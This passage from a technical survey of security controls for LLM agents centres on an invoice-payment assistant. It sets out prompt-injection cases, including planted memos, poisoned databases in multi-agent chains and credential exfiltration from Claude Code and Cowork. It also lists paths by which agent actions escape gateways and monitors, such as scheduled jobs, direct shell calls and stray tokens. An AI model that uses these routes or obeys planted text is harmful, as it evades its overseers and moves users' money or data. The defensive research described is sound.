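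The labels can't show whether the amount is right. If planted text makes the quarantined model read 420 as 480, the label still correctly gives invoice NP-2041 as the source. The Sapien policy appears to avoid this only because its invoice tool returns the total as a separate field. If the invoice is a scanned page, something has to read the total from the page first, and planted text might cause an error there too. L1 still limits the loss to $500 per payment, and the money goes to Northgate's real account.

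Nikolaou and colleagues give a stricter example rule, which forbids any transfer whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. That rule would stop the assistant from paying any invoice, since every amount comes from a supplier. For L3, labeling data only as "trusted" or "untrusted" is too coarse, because the policy has to distinguish an invoice from, for example, an email that mentions a sum of money.

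When CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo in 2025, it was much more secure than restricting the agent's tools, marking untrusted text or repeating the user's request. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the reduction in completed tasks comparatively modest. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested CaMeL and another defence, DRIFT, with more recent models and newly generated attacks. Attacks succeeded in a few per cent of cases, but with some models the protected agents completed fewer than a third of ordinary tasks.

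A fixed program also makes CaMeL less flexible than Sapien. If NP-2041 turns out to be a credit note, the program can handle it only if the planning model has already written a branch for credit notes. An agent under Sapien can look for another way to do the task, as long as the policy permits it.

### Checking the order before anything runs

A CaMeL program exists before the first tool call, so another program can check it in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues translate the CaMeL program into a finite set of states and use a model checker, a program that examines every possible path through those states. In one of their examples, a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL alone might detect the missing approval only at the end of a long investigation. The model checker finds the fault before the investigation starts and returns a path that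 breaks the rule, which the planning model can use to repair the program.

A company could use the same method to require that a program check the supplier list before making a payment, whichever path it takes. The method couldn't check in advance that the payment equals the invoice total, because nobody knows the total until the program runs. It also treats a loop as if it could stop after any number of rounds, so it sometimes rejects a safe program.

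### Passing data on

CaMeL's labels for permitted readers address a different risk, that an agent will send somebody information that it needs for its work but must not share with them. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, asked models from DeepSeek and Anthropic to prepare a product offer for a made-up customer whose profile included age, gender, income and occupation. A planted memo claimed that the offer had to contain these details. The instructions restricted their use in 90 sessions, but the models still put protected details into the tool call in 40 of those sessions. Even under the strictest wording, they did so in 8 of 30 sessions. A label check could have blocked those calls without relying on the model, if the profile's fields had the right labels.

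Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. One agent read the database, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. An instruction hidden in the database asked for the data to go to an outside email address. The first two agents treated this text as untrusted data. The coordinator then included the summary in its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction from its user. The third agent's planning model read the hidden instruction and added a step to its program to send an email.

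Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately, so the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. The weakness is real, but the benchmark's attacks rarely exploited it. An attacker who knew how a company's agents were connected could target it directly.

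To recover the missing labels, the monitor needs a record of which results influenced which later actions, such as the one FORGE keeps. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a simple list of messages and calls doesn't show these connections. If one agent reads two invoices while another makes a payment, a chronological log can't show which invoice led to the payment.

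### From typed tools to a general shell

These rules work best when a tool's arguments show what it will do. Suppose an agent has one tool for copying files and another for uploading them, and must not upload anything from a confidential list of servers. The monitor can label the list as sensitive, give every copy the same label and block the upload of any labeled file. It can determine from a call such as `copy_file("servers.csv", "report.txt")` that `report.txt` needs the same label as `servers.csv`.

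Coding agents usually have a shell, which runs whatever commands the model writes. A command such as `python report.py` doesn't show which files the script will read or where it will send them. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by running each command in a temporary copy of the file system and recording its requests to the operating system. A local proxy holds any network request until Tether has checked it. Tether makes the changes permanent if the policy permits everything the command did, and discards them otherwise.

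In the main example for Tether, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies the confidential server list over it, and then uploads the report again with the same command. Tether allows the first upload but refuses the second, because the report now has the list's label. The label follows the data through any number of copies.

But the operating system's records show only that a process read one file and later wrote another, not whether anything from the first ended up in the second. To avoid missing a leak, Tether treats the second file as containing data from the first. Similarly, the common command `grep -r` searches every file in a folder for a word, including confidential files, so Tether treats the agent as having read them even if none of their contents appeared in the results. The rule is therefore exact for a copying tool but only approximate for a shell, where it produces false blocks.

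Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs from two benchmarks for coding agents, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. Tether stopped all 344 runs that contained an attack and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. Reading confidential files, for example with `grep -r`, caused 17 of the false blocks. Most of the others came from unrequested edits to protected files, which a company might well want to block.

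The perfect score covers only runs in which Tether could trace every action, which excludes runs that used databases or background programs. The researchers also refined their policy by testing it on benchmark runs, so the policy may do worse on new runs. They didn't run the same tasks with typed tools, so the study doesn't show how many of the false blocks such tools would have avoided.

L3 would be even harder to enforce for an invoice assistant with a shell. A script might open thirty invoices and then send a payment request to the bank. A monitor could not tell from the operating system's records which file, if any, the amount came from. Tiffany and colleagues faced the same difficulty on Toolathlon. They removed the tool that runs arbitrary Python code and required Sapien's policies to restrict the commands agents could run in the terminal. A company can likewise limit its assistant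 by giving it `read_invoice` and `pay_supplier` but no shell.

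## Actions that do not pass through the check

Suppose the company gives the invoice assistant a shell after all, to unpack the zip files some suppliers send. The gateway still refuses every call to `pay_supplier` above $500. But the assistant can now write a command that contacts the bank's payment service directly, and if the bank credential is on the same machine, a $620 payment can go through. The rule for L1 is correct, but the gateway never applies it to this payment, so the mechanism fails Anderson's requirement that the monitor always run.

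*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) reports on two agent programs that could use an external gateway but still had their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. In both, the model carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools and never consulted the gateway. The gateway reduced successful attacks to zero for all 15 models tested in the same study, but that result covers only calls that went through it.

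### Fifteen paths to an effect

In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) tried to measure how much of an agent's activity a control evaluates. They listed 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect. Some go through a tool server, a separate program that supplies tools to the agent, and others through a shell command, a direct network connection or a second agent. They then worked out which paths the control would check in each of eight designs. One design had no control, and the other seven placed the control in different locations or combined it with other restrictions.

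Checks in the kernel, the core of the operating system, cover the widest range of actions. Programs must go through the kernel, using requests known as system calls, to open a file, start another program or use the network.

| Where the control sits | Paths it checks, of 15 | What it can read about an action |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for tool servers reached over the web | 1 | The whole request, including tool name and arguments |
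| The same gateway, with other network traffic blocked | 1 | The same |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with other network traffic blocked | 3 | The same |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| The harness's permission system plus a gateway | 5 | All of the above |
| Policy engine inside the harness's process | 5 | Argument values |
| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

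These counts exclude paths where whether an action is checked depends on how a company has connected the parts. Toyoda and colleagues classify AgentSpec, Progent, FORGE and CaMeL as policy engines inside the harness's process. These systems would check about a third of the paths, however precise their rules are.

Five paths escape every design except the one in the kernel:

- The harness's own code reads or writes a file directly.
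- The agent contacts another program on the same machine, which acts on the request or passes it on.
- The agent leaves a job with a scheduler, which runs it later.
- A process keeps running after the tool call that started it has returned.
- A tool server sends a request back to the harness.

If the assistant schedules a payment script for midnight, a check on tool calls can evaluate the command that creates the job, but not what the script does when it runs. Adding a gateway to the harness's permission system doesn't help, because the script's actions pass through neither. A control in the kernel catches the script only if it triggers an operation that the control monitors.

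The boundaries between the paths are debatable. Toyoda and colleagues cite Claude Code's file tools as an example of the harness acting directly, outside the reach of its permission system. But according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, Claude Code originally asked users to approve every write, so its permission system did cover at least some of these actions. The list of fifteen paths may also be incomplete. The researchers and two AI models proposed paths and reviewed each other's lists until they agreed, but they could all have missed one.

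### What the controls missed

To test their predictions, Toyoda and colleagues replayed a fixed set of 15 actions under each design, with no model involved. A separate sensor recorded what happened in the kernel, and they compared its record with the control's log. They counted an action as checked if the control had evaluated it, bypassed if it took effect without being evaluated, and prevented if something other than the policy, such as a closed network, had blocked it.

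Seven of the 15 actions were tool calls. The other eight wrote files, started processes, opened network connections or accessed credentials. Together, the harness's permission system and Microsoft's gateway evaluated all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked in every run. The designs that blocked other network traffic prevented the two direct network actions.

ActPlane, a control in the kernel, produced nearly the opposite result. It evaluated seven of the eight actions that weren't tool calls, allowing six and denying one, but missed the eighth, a network message, and all seven tool calls. The 13 paths in the table are therefore the most that a control in the kernel could check, and ActPlane monitored only some of the necessary operations. Toyoda and colleagues didn't test ActPlane together with the other controls, but if the results add up, together they would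 have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

The 15 actions came from only four of the 15 paths. Only one of those four is among the five paths that escape every design outside the kernel, so the claim about the other four escaping paths rests on reasoning alone. That reasoning is fairly convincing, but the paths still need to be tested. The study also measured only whether a control evaluated an action, not whether its decision was right.

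Enforcing L1 requires knowing the payment amount. A gateway receives the amount and the account number as fields in the call. The kernel handles an encrypted connection to a network address, which looks much the same whether the payment is $42 or $4,200. But the gateway receives no information about connections that bypass it. A sensible design therefore checks payments at the gateway and confines the assistant so that every payment must go through it.

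### Files and processes

File and process isolation limits what the agent's programs can read, change or interfere with on a machine. Anthropic uses three forms of it. On its chat website, Claude runs code in a temporary container, an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers with no access to the user's computer. Claude Code works on the developer's own machine, where a sandbox lets its commands read files but write only in the project folder. Claude Cowork, an assistant for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, which acts as a separate computer with its own kernel and files. Only folders the user has shared and Claude's own settings folder are visible inside it.

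For the invoice assistant, this kind of isolation can protect the policy, L2's ledger and the program that applies them, but not the files the assistant needs for its work. Cowork can share a folder so that files can be changed but not deleted, but a deceived assistant could still corrupt every invoice in it. A link inside the folder may also point to a file elsewhere on the machine, so the sandbox has to follow the link before deciding whether to allow access.

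Some tools may run outside the isolation. Anthropic first ran Cowork's local tool servers inside the virtual machine, then moved them onto the user's computer because some had to work with programs there. The virtual machine no longer limits what these servers do, and Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user chooses to install.

Read access can do as much harm as write access. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions. One step was to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 repetitions. Safeguards that look for departures from the user's wishes could not catch this, because the request came from the user. Anthropic concluded that the only measures that would have worked were keeping the credentials file out of the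 agent's reach and blocking the upload.

### The network

A closed network limits the destinations an agent can reach. The Amazon product that Brooker describes has such a network, with the gateway as "the singular hole in the box". Kodathala describes a similar setup where the agent has no access to the host's files and its internal network leads only to the gateway. A built-in shell may still run commands there, but they can't reach the bank. *Aegis OS* (2026), a design for running several coding agents, lets each sandbox connect only to its own proxy, a program that forwards network requests. Each connection must include a random token, so that one agent can't use another's proxy and the permissions that go with it.

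A list of allowed addresses does not stop an agent from sending data to an attacker's account at one of those addresses. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's service to work, so its proxy allowed that address. An outside report showed that a malicious file in a shared folder could give Claude instructions and an attacker's access key, which Claude then used to upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because the address was on its list.

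Anthropic now says that allowing an address grants access to every function available there. It fixed the problem with a proxy that accepts only requests carrying the access token issued to that virtual machine. Similarly, allowing the invoice assistant to reach the bank's address would give it access to everything the bank offers there, including payments of any size. The company should therefore allow only the gateway's address.

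### Credentials

Even if the assistant reaches the bank, the bank will reject a payment request that lacks a valid credential. The company can keep that credential on the gateway, which attaches it only after a payment passes the check. In Kodathala's version, the agent refers to a secret by a placeholder name, and the gateway substitutes the real value once it has allowed the call. Kodathala considers this the strongest of three ways to close the bypass, ahead of the closed network and a program that checks the agent's settings.

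Keeping credentials outside the agent's environment also covers paths that nobody has listed. A scheduled job, a forgotten background process and a shell command all lack the credential. The PocketOS agent couldn't have found its stray token if every token had been kept outside its environment. Stray credentials are common enough to plan for. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security architecture for agents in healthcare, reports that an audit found them in shell startup files, project settings and configuration files that any user of the machine could read.

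That architecture moves all credentials into a separate container next to the agent's. The agent sends each request to a proxy in that container, which adds the required credentials and forwards the request. An attacker who takes over the agent can't copy the credentials but can still use the proxy, so the proxy also restricts the destination, size and rate of requests.

Restricting a credential to one destination isn't always enough. *Aegis OS* gives the example of a token for GitHub, a service that stores source code. If the proxy attaches the token to any request for GitHub's address, an agent with access to private code could publish that code there, even though the token went only to its proper destination. Likewise, the gateway in the invoice example has to check the amount and the account before it adds the bank credential.

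Withholding credentials doesn't protect resources that don't require them. The assistant can delete a local file without a password, so the company still needs file isolation.

### Enforcing rules in the kernel

A company may want to control local actions more finely than a sandbox allows. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) attaches small checking programs to the points where the Linux kernel starts a process, handles a file or opens a network connection. The rules apply to the agent and to every process it starts, including a script that another script started.

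One ActPlane rule stops an agent from committing code (recording a new version in Git) unless the tests have passed since the last change. If the agent puts the commit command in a script called `release.sh`, a check on tool calls might receive only the script's name, but ActPlane detects the commit when the script starts Git. Like Tether, ActPlane also tracks data with labels, so a rule can block a process that has read a secrets file from connecting to an outside address.

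ActPlane can block an operation before it happens, kill the process just afterwards, or notify the agent without stopping anything. Killing the process may be too late to prevent a deletion or a payment.

Zheng and colleagues took 38 rules from real software projects and had a language model translate them into ActPlane's format. They then replayed 190 recorded sessions, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while three alternatives that worked at the level of tool calls detected 34–40%. The alternatives did about as well as ActPlane when the agent broke a rule directly, but detected almost nothing when the forbidden action was hidden inside an ordinary-looking file.

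ActPlane also intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 sessions in which the agent followed the rules, nearly always because the translated rule was too broad. When the agent received a reason for the refusal, it went on to comply after 97.7% of detected violations, compared with 31.4% when it received only an error message.

In a second test, agents without ActPlane reached an unsafe outcome in 106 of 361 workplace and personal-assistant tasks. ActPlane stopped 78 of those outcomes, but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The 28 it missed included harmful chat messages, unsafe text written to files, and changes inside a database or web service. A payment through a bank's website is a change inside a web service, so ActPlane could not replace the gateway for L1.

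ActPlane slows programs only slightly. With 32 rules, it added 1.9% to the running time of a replayed agent session and 6.5% to that of a Linux kernel build, which starts processes and uses files much more heavily. With 100 rules, the overhead was at most 8.4%.

### Adding meaning to system calls

*AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) combines control of system calls with information about the task. In one example, an attacker provides a tool that supposedly validates a code change. The tool does validate the change, but it also deletes a system file that holds group passwords. Both the tool call and its result look harmless.

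AgentBouncer makes the kernel hold each relevant system call until a program outside the agent's container decides whether to allow it. A fixed list decides the common cases. For the rest, a language model receives the user's task, the current tool call and the agent's explanation for it, and judges whether the operation is safe and necessary. In the example, AgentBouncer refuses only the deletion, and the agent finishes its task. A rival system monitored the same kind of operation but reacted afterwards, so it killed the tool's process when the file was already gone.

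A system call for network traffic shows only a numerical address and a port, so AgentBouncer forces outgoing traffic through a proxy that can decrypt web requests. The model can then judge the full web address and the data the agent is sending.

Joos and Pradel tested 340 attacks on a coding agent. Without a defence, 99.4% succeeded. A defence called AgentBouncer reduced that to 10.6%. Drift, which checks tool calls against a plan, reduced it only to 83.5%, mainly because malicious tools and poisoned code left nothing suspicious in the calls. AgentBouncer didn't noticeably reduce the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed, but it added an average of 47 seconds to each.

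An ordinary task required about 28,000 decisions, and the language model made only about eight of them. When Joos and Pradel removed the model and refused everything outside the fixed list, no attack succeeded, but the share of tasks completed fell from 73% to 8%. With the model in place, most of the successful attacks involved an operation that it had classified as harmless, such as reading a possibly sensitive file. An assistant that only pays invoices needs the same few resources every day, so the company could probably write a fixed list for it and leave the model out.

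### Testing the isolation

One wrong setting can undo any of these measures without producing an error. According to Anadolu Agency, AI laboratories disclosed in 2026 that misconfigured test environments had let agents reach real systems. In one case, which Anthropic made public in July, agents reached the systems of three organisations.

Anthropic's account of its own products suggests looking first at custom-built components and at code that runs during startup. The widely used isolation software held up, but the list-checking proxy that Anthropic had written itself failed. Anthropic also received three reports of attacks on Claude Code that took effect before the user had agreed to trust a folder. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the folder's settings during startup and ran a command that an attacker had put there. The sandbox and the permission prompts are of little use against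 code that runs before they take effect.

A control may also be running but not yet enforcing anything. Before each measurement, Toyoda and colleagues therefore submitted an action that the policy had to deny, and continued only once the control had refused it and logged the refusal. They had reason to check, since ActPlane failed to load on two of the three kernel versions they mention. A routine system update could disable this kind of enforcement while a company's agents kept working as usual.

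*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) reports 16 probes run from inside a sandbox whose credentials were in an external vault. The probes found no secrets in 20 environment variables, which programs often use to store settings and passwords, or in 12 usual locations for credential files. One probe also confirmed that a request to GitHub still succeeded with a credential added outside the sandbox. Without a test like that, an empty search could mean that nobody had set up the credential.

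For the invoice assistant, a tester could work from inside the sandbox and submit a $501 payment to the gateway, connect directly to the bank, search for the bank credential, try to edit L2's ledger, and schedule a job to try each of these later. Every attempt should fail, while a valid $420 payment should still go through. The tester should use a test account at the bank and check its records as well as the gateway's log, because a payment that bypasses the gateway won't appear in the log. Kodathala recommends running the settings check automatically with every software change, since a later update could switch a built-in tool back on.

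Isolation can make a breach harder to notice if the tests miss something. Corporate customers asked Anthropic why their security software couldn't monitor Claude Cowork. The virtual machine that contained Claude also blocked their software. Administrators can now export Cowork's event logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

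## Limits enforced by the resource itself

The company's bank can decline any payment above $500, whether the request came through the gateway, from a shell command or from a job the assistant scheduled for midnight, because every payment must go through the account. Similarly, a database can refuse to delete a table, and a motor can have a switch that cuts the power when it overheats. A limit at the resource works without a list of paths like Toyoda and colleagues' list of fifteen, which may be incomplete.

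The drawback is that the resource has little information about the task. The bank knows the payee and the amount, but not what the clerk asked for or what is on the invoice.

| Resource | Who enforces the limit | What the enforcer knows | What people can reverse | What gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank account, card or wallet | The bank, the card issuer or a program on a blockchain | Payer, payee, amount and time | Some card payments, few bank transfers, no blockchain transfers | A wrong payment within the caps |
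| Database | The database server | The login, the command and the stored data | Changes, if a good backup exists, but not leaks | A harmful change that the login permits |
| Cloud account | The cloud provider | The credential, the operation and its target | Many deletions, for a limited time, but not money spent | Waste within the quota |
| Machine | A switch or controller in the machine | Its own sensor readings | Little, once something has broken | A needless action that is physically safe |

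### Caps on a card or wallet

A bank or card issuer can cap each payment and the daily total, restrict payments to a list of approved payees, and set an expiry date. It applies these limits when the payment request arrives, before any money moves.

A daily cap for each payee doesn't enforce L2. If the company has 40 approved suppliers and caps each at $1,000 a day, the assistant can pay out $40,000 a day. The payment provider Dakota supports both per-payee and overall caps. It requires an overall cap whenever someone adds a payee to an agent's permissions, because each new payee would otherwise increase the total the agent could spend. Dakota also counts a scheduled payment against the budget for the period in which it falls due, so the assistant can't schedule $1,000 for tomorrow and then spend another $1,000 that day.

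No bank reviews transfers on a blockchain, and whoever has the private key of an ordinary wallet can move everything in it. Alqithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, contrasts such keys with those for ordinary web services, which a company can restrict to certain functions. Some newer wallets are smart contracts, which are programs that the blockchain runs. They can enforce the same caps and payee lists as a bank by refusing transfers that break them, even correctly signed ones.

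These caps matter more on a blockchain because nobody can reverse a completed transfer. However, they don't ensure that the agent gets a fair return. A $500 cap lets an agent exchange $400 of one currency for another, however little it gets back. Because pending transactions are public, other traders can profit at the agent's expense by placing their own just before or after the exchange.

### Signed payment mandates

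A cap on a card applies to everything bought with the card. Two draft standards instead let a user sign limits for one task, and the companies processing the payment check them. They are Google's AP2, the protocol that *Whispers of Wealth* tested, and Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)*, still at version 0.1. In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that develops login standards, took both as starting points for a common standard. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group working on payments, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026).

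AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes what happens when the user won't be present at the purchase:

1. The agent drafts an "open" mandate, which lists limits such as a maximum amount and the permitted payees.
2. A screen that no language model may control shows the mandate to the user, who signs it.
3. The agent finds something to buy, gets a signed checkout from the merchant, and signs a "closed" mandate with the exact payee and amount.
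4. The credential provider, which supplies the card or other means of payment, checks the closed mandate against the open one. The card network may check it too.
5. The merchant checks a separate pair of mandates that covers the goods, and its payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to this checkout.

Ordinary code must perform all these checks, even at a company that uses a language model for the rest of the transaction. But the agent drafts the limits, so if a deceived agent asks for a maximum of $5,000, the person looking at the screen in step 2 has to notice that the amount is wrong.

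AP2 is designed for shopping, and its first version mainly supports cards. A supplier that accepts cards could still present an invoice as a checkout. The constraints in AP2's *Payment Mandate* would then cover most of L1 to L3:

| Limit | Constraint in the mandate | Can the provider enforce it without the invoice? |
|---|---|---|
| L1, at most $500 per payment | Amount range | Yes |
| L2, at most $1,000 a day | Budget, in a mandate for one day | Yes, if it counts every payment |
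| L3, approved suppliers only | Allowed payees | Yes |
| L3, only the amount on an invoice the assistant has read | None | No |

L2 takes some work because the budget applies to a whole mandate rather than to each day. Setting the frequency to "daily" doesn't help, since that would allow only one payment a day. The company would have to sign a new $1,000 mandate for each day, with a matching execution date.

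Somebody also has to keep the running total of payments. Several companies may check the same mandate, and a company that processes only some of the payments will calculate too low a total. EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards for chip cards, lists cumulative budgets among the cases that may require a shared record. Its draft framework for card payments by agents proposes a common service where the companies involved could store and look up what the user has authorised.

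Two details of AP2 could weaken these limits. First, to prevent double spending, the protocol forbids the agent to present another open mandate unless the previous one has been rejected. This rule relies on the agent to comply, and the agent is the one party that is expected to run on a language model under AP2, so the credential provider should also keep a record of used mandates. Second, the units are unclear. AP2 defines an amount range in whole cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, and the budget constraint has no stated unit. If the company writes 100,000 and means cents, a provider that assumes dollars will raise L2 from $1,000 to $100,000.

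The provider can't enforce the last part of L3 because the payment mandate doesn't include the invoice. To protect the user's privacy, AP2 includes only a hash of the checkout, a short code computed from its contents that doesn't reveal them. The provider can confirm that $420 is going to Northgate, but not that invoice NP-2041 is for $420. Northgate can compare the payment with its own records, but it has little reason to object to an overpayment.

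The company could close this gap by having its gateway read the invoice and then signing a mandate whose minimum and maximum are both 42,000 cents. The provider would then accept only that amount, but it would still depend on the gateway reading the invoice correctly.

A signed mandate can also go out of date, as an approval can while a payment waits in a queue. According to a draft submitted to the IETF, which publishes internet standards, the limits in Verifiable Intent don't tie an action to the state of the world at the time of the action. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish, and the mandate in its worked example lasts an hour.

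### Database permissions

A database server decides what each login may do. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the company could give its assistant these permissions:

```
GRANT SELECT ON suppliers, invoices TO invoice_assistant;

ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY leeds_only ON invoices
  FOR SELECT TO invoice_assistant
  USING (office = 'Leeds');
```

The first command lets the assistant read two tables but not change them. If planted text leads it to try to replace Northgate's account number, the server rejects the change, even if the assistant has a shell and knows its own password. This protects the list that L3 depends on. The other two commands restrict the assistant to invoices from the Leeds office. The server leaves all other rows out of the results, however the assistant words its query.

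These restrictions work only if the assistant uses a login they apply to. By default, PostgreSQL doesn't apply row policies to the owner of a table or to administrators. Many applications use the same login that created their tables, and an assistant that also uses that login can read every row.

A default setting is weaker than a permission. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can make a login's sessions read-only by default and limit how long their queries run, but any session can turn off either setting with one command. By contrast, a login without permission to update a table can't grant itself that permission.

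Read permission doesn't limit what the assistant does with the data afterwards. If it can read Mrs Okafor's name and address, it can put them in an email without involving the database. The company can enforce some of L4 earlier by withholding the columns that hold customers' names and addresses. The assistant then can't leak those columns, though it may still find Mrs Okafor's name in an email from the clerk.

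### Cloud quotas, backups and recovery

Cloud providers limit how much an account can run at once. Amazon Web Services, for example, sets quotas on computing capacity in each region. A quota that keeps the total cost of running machines to $20 a minute gives the enforcer for the scanning machines the maximum spending rate it needs, even when other agents share the account. A cloud budget is usually much weaker because by default it only sends an alert, and the billing data behind it may be hours old.

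Many providers also offer deletion protection. Amazon's managed database service won't delete a protected database until somebody turns the protection off. This prevents accidental deletion, but an agent with permission to change the database's settings and to delete the database can turn the protection off first. The company has to withhold both permissions.

Backups need the same separation. PocketOS lost its backups along with its data because one token could delete both. A company can keep copies in a second account that the agent has no credential for. It can also make them undeletable for a fixed period. In the strictest mode of Amazon's storage service, nobody, not even the account's administrator, can delete a locked file before its retention period ends, except by closing the whole account.

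Recovery reduces the harm from a mistake that every check allowed. If the company copies its database at 2 a.m. and an agent deletes it at 4 p.m., the company loses 14 hours of changes and the time it takes to restore the rest. With more frequent copies, it would lose fewer changes. The company also has to notice the mistake while a good copy still exists. If the assistant corrupts some supplier records on the 1st, the company keeps each copy for 14 days and nobody finds the error until the 20th, every remaining copy contains the error.

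Whether an action can be undone affects how much freedom an agent can safely have. The company can let the assistant correct invoice records without approval if it keeps old versions, since a wrong correction takes only a few minutes to reverse. It needs stricter limits on payments and emails, because a backup can't retrieve money or undo the disclosure of an address to a stranger. A delay can help with payments. If the bank holds the first transfer to any new payee for a day, somebody has time to cancel it, just as Railway's 48-hour delay gives customers time to rescue a volume.

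A company can recover some card payments by disputing them. AP2's signed mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what the user authorised, but they can also weaken the company's case. If a payment to the wrong supplier met every limit in the mandate, the documents show that the company permitted it.

### Checking decisions against physics

A payment provider can't tell whether $420 is the right amount, but in a physical system some values are impossible. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) uses such physical limits to check an agent that decides when engines need maintenance. A model estimates from sensor readings how many cycles of use an engine has left, and the agent orders work based on that estimate and the maintenance manuals. An attacker can plant text in a manual or slightly alter the sensor readings. A tool call that lists a healthy engine as having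 three cycles left can still satisfy every rule about tools and where data comes from.

The first of ConfGuard's two checks tests the prediction. An engine's remaining life never rises, and it falls by at most one cycle for each cycle of use. If an engine had 80 cycles left ten cycles ago, it should have about 70 now. ConfGuard makes this calculation for the last 30 predictions it accepted, takes the median, and sends the case to a person if the new prediction is too far from that median. Arunkumar and colleagues set the allowed distance using records of engines that were not under attack, so that on average at most 5% of the readings in such records go to a person.

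The second check tests the agent's decision. The predictions have an error margin of about 28 cycles, so an estimate of 70 means a range of 42 to 98. A fixed rule converts this range into one of three decisions (maintain now, inspect or do nothing), in this case inspect. If the agent orders immediate maintenance because of a forged bulletin, it may still report the 70 correctly, and a check on the number alone would allow the order. ConfGuard refuses it because the decision doesn't match the rule. The agent gets one more attempt before the case goes to a person.

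Arunkumar and colleagues tested the checks on simulated aircraft engines with Qwen3-14B, a small open model:

| Defence | Planted text changed the decision | Altered sensors led to a harmful decision |
|---|---|---|
| The rule in the prompt | 29% | 54% |
| The same, with a Progent-style check on tools and data origin | 29% | 54% |
| The same prompt, with the check on predictions | 26% | 8% |
| The same prompt, with the check on decisions | 0% | 88% |
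| The same prompt, with both of ConfGuard's checks | 0% | 12% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the second check refuses exactly what the study counts as a successful text attack. The 88% is more informative because it shows that a check can make things worse if an attacker controls its inputs. With only the rule in its prompt, the model sometimes ordered a harmless inspection when the altered readings called for immediate maintenance. The second check rejected those inspections and made the agent act on the false readings.

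With both checks, 8% of ordinary decisions went to a person. The agent made the rest, and all of them followed the rule. When the rule was only in the prompt, 59% of the agent's ordinary decisions followed it.

Under the published rule, an engine gets immediate maintenance only if the top of the range is below 25 cycles. The range extends 28 cycles above the estimate, so the engine's predicted life would have to be below zero. The reported results don't fit this rule, and in other passages it is enough for the range to extend below 25. The experiments probably used that version, so the percentages apply to a somewhat different rule from the printed one.

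Arunkumar and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the checks worked. With one attempt, they could trigger needless maintenance on 4.6% of readings from healthy engines, compared with 53% if the first check used only a fixed range of possible values. Attackers who shifted the prediction a little at a time eventually succeeded on 64% of healthy readings, because each accepted prediction became part of the history for the next. Updating the history only at an inspection every 25 cycles reduced this to 48%. Attackers who made no attempt to hide sent 96% of decisions to a person, which left the agent almost useless.

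ConfGuard also does little to stop orders that have the right urgency but the wrong part number. With both checks in place, planted text caused this error in 16% of cases. Adding the Progent-style check reduced the rate to zero, although 24% of those cases then went to a person.

ConfGuard resembles a hardware interlock, a device that physically prevents a machine from doing something dangerous, such as the switch that stops a microwave oven when the door opens. The switch works whatever the oven's software does, and someone can test it by opening the door. ConfGuard can check for much subtler problems, such as an engine wearing out too quickly, but it is software in the plant's control system. It covers only the decisions that pass through it and relies on sensor data that the attacker may have altered. A plant could use ConfGuard to catch implausible decisions and also fit each machine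 with a cut-off that has its own sensor.

### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a resource can apply its permissions correctly and still allow a harmful action. A company let customers run a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory, where it recorded usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Customers could tell the compiler where to save debugging information, and when one of them gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the records.

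The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to the file, but it could not detect that the permission came from the company and the file name from a customer. The compiler was the confused deputy, since it used one party's authority to carry out another party's request.

An invoice assistant's authority over the bank account comes from the company, but the details of a payment may come from whoever wrote the invoice. If a line planted in the invoice leads the assistant to request $480 when the clerk approved $420, the bank still receives a valid credential and an amount below its cap.

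Hardy's remedy was to require permission to come with the request. The customer would have to supply both a file name and the right to write to that file, and no customer had that right for the billing records. The company can do something similar by having its database connection use the permissions of whoever made the request. A clerk then can't use the assistant to read payroll data that only the finance manager may see. A payment mandate limited to one supplier and one amount works in much the same way.

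Such permissions limit what a deceived assistant can do, but they don't show what the person wanted. An assistant deceived by planted text while working for the finance manager still has the manager's access to the payroll.

Suppose an attacker takes over both the assistant and the gateway, and the company notices after three days. If the bank enforces L1, L2 and the supplier list, at most $3,000 can leave the account, all of it to approved suppliers. But within those limits, the bank would still pay an invoice that the clerk had asked the assistant to hold. A check that blocks this payment must use the clerk's instruction as well as the payment details, and the natural place for that check is the company's own software.

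## Who may set and change a limit

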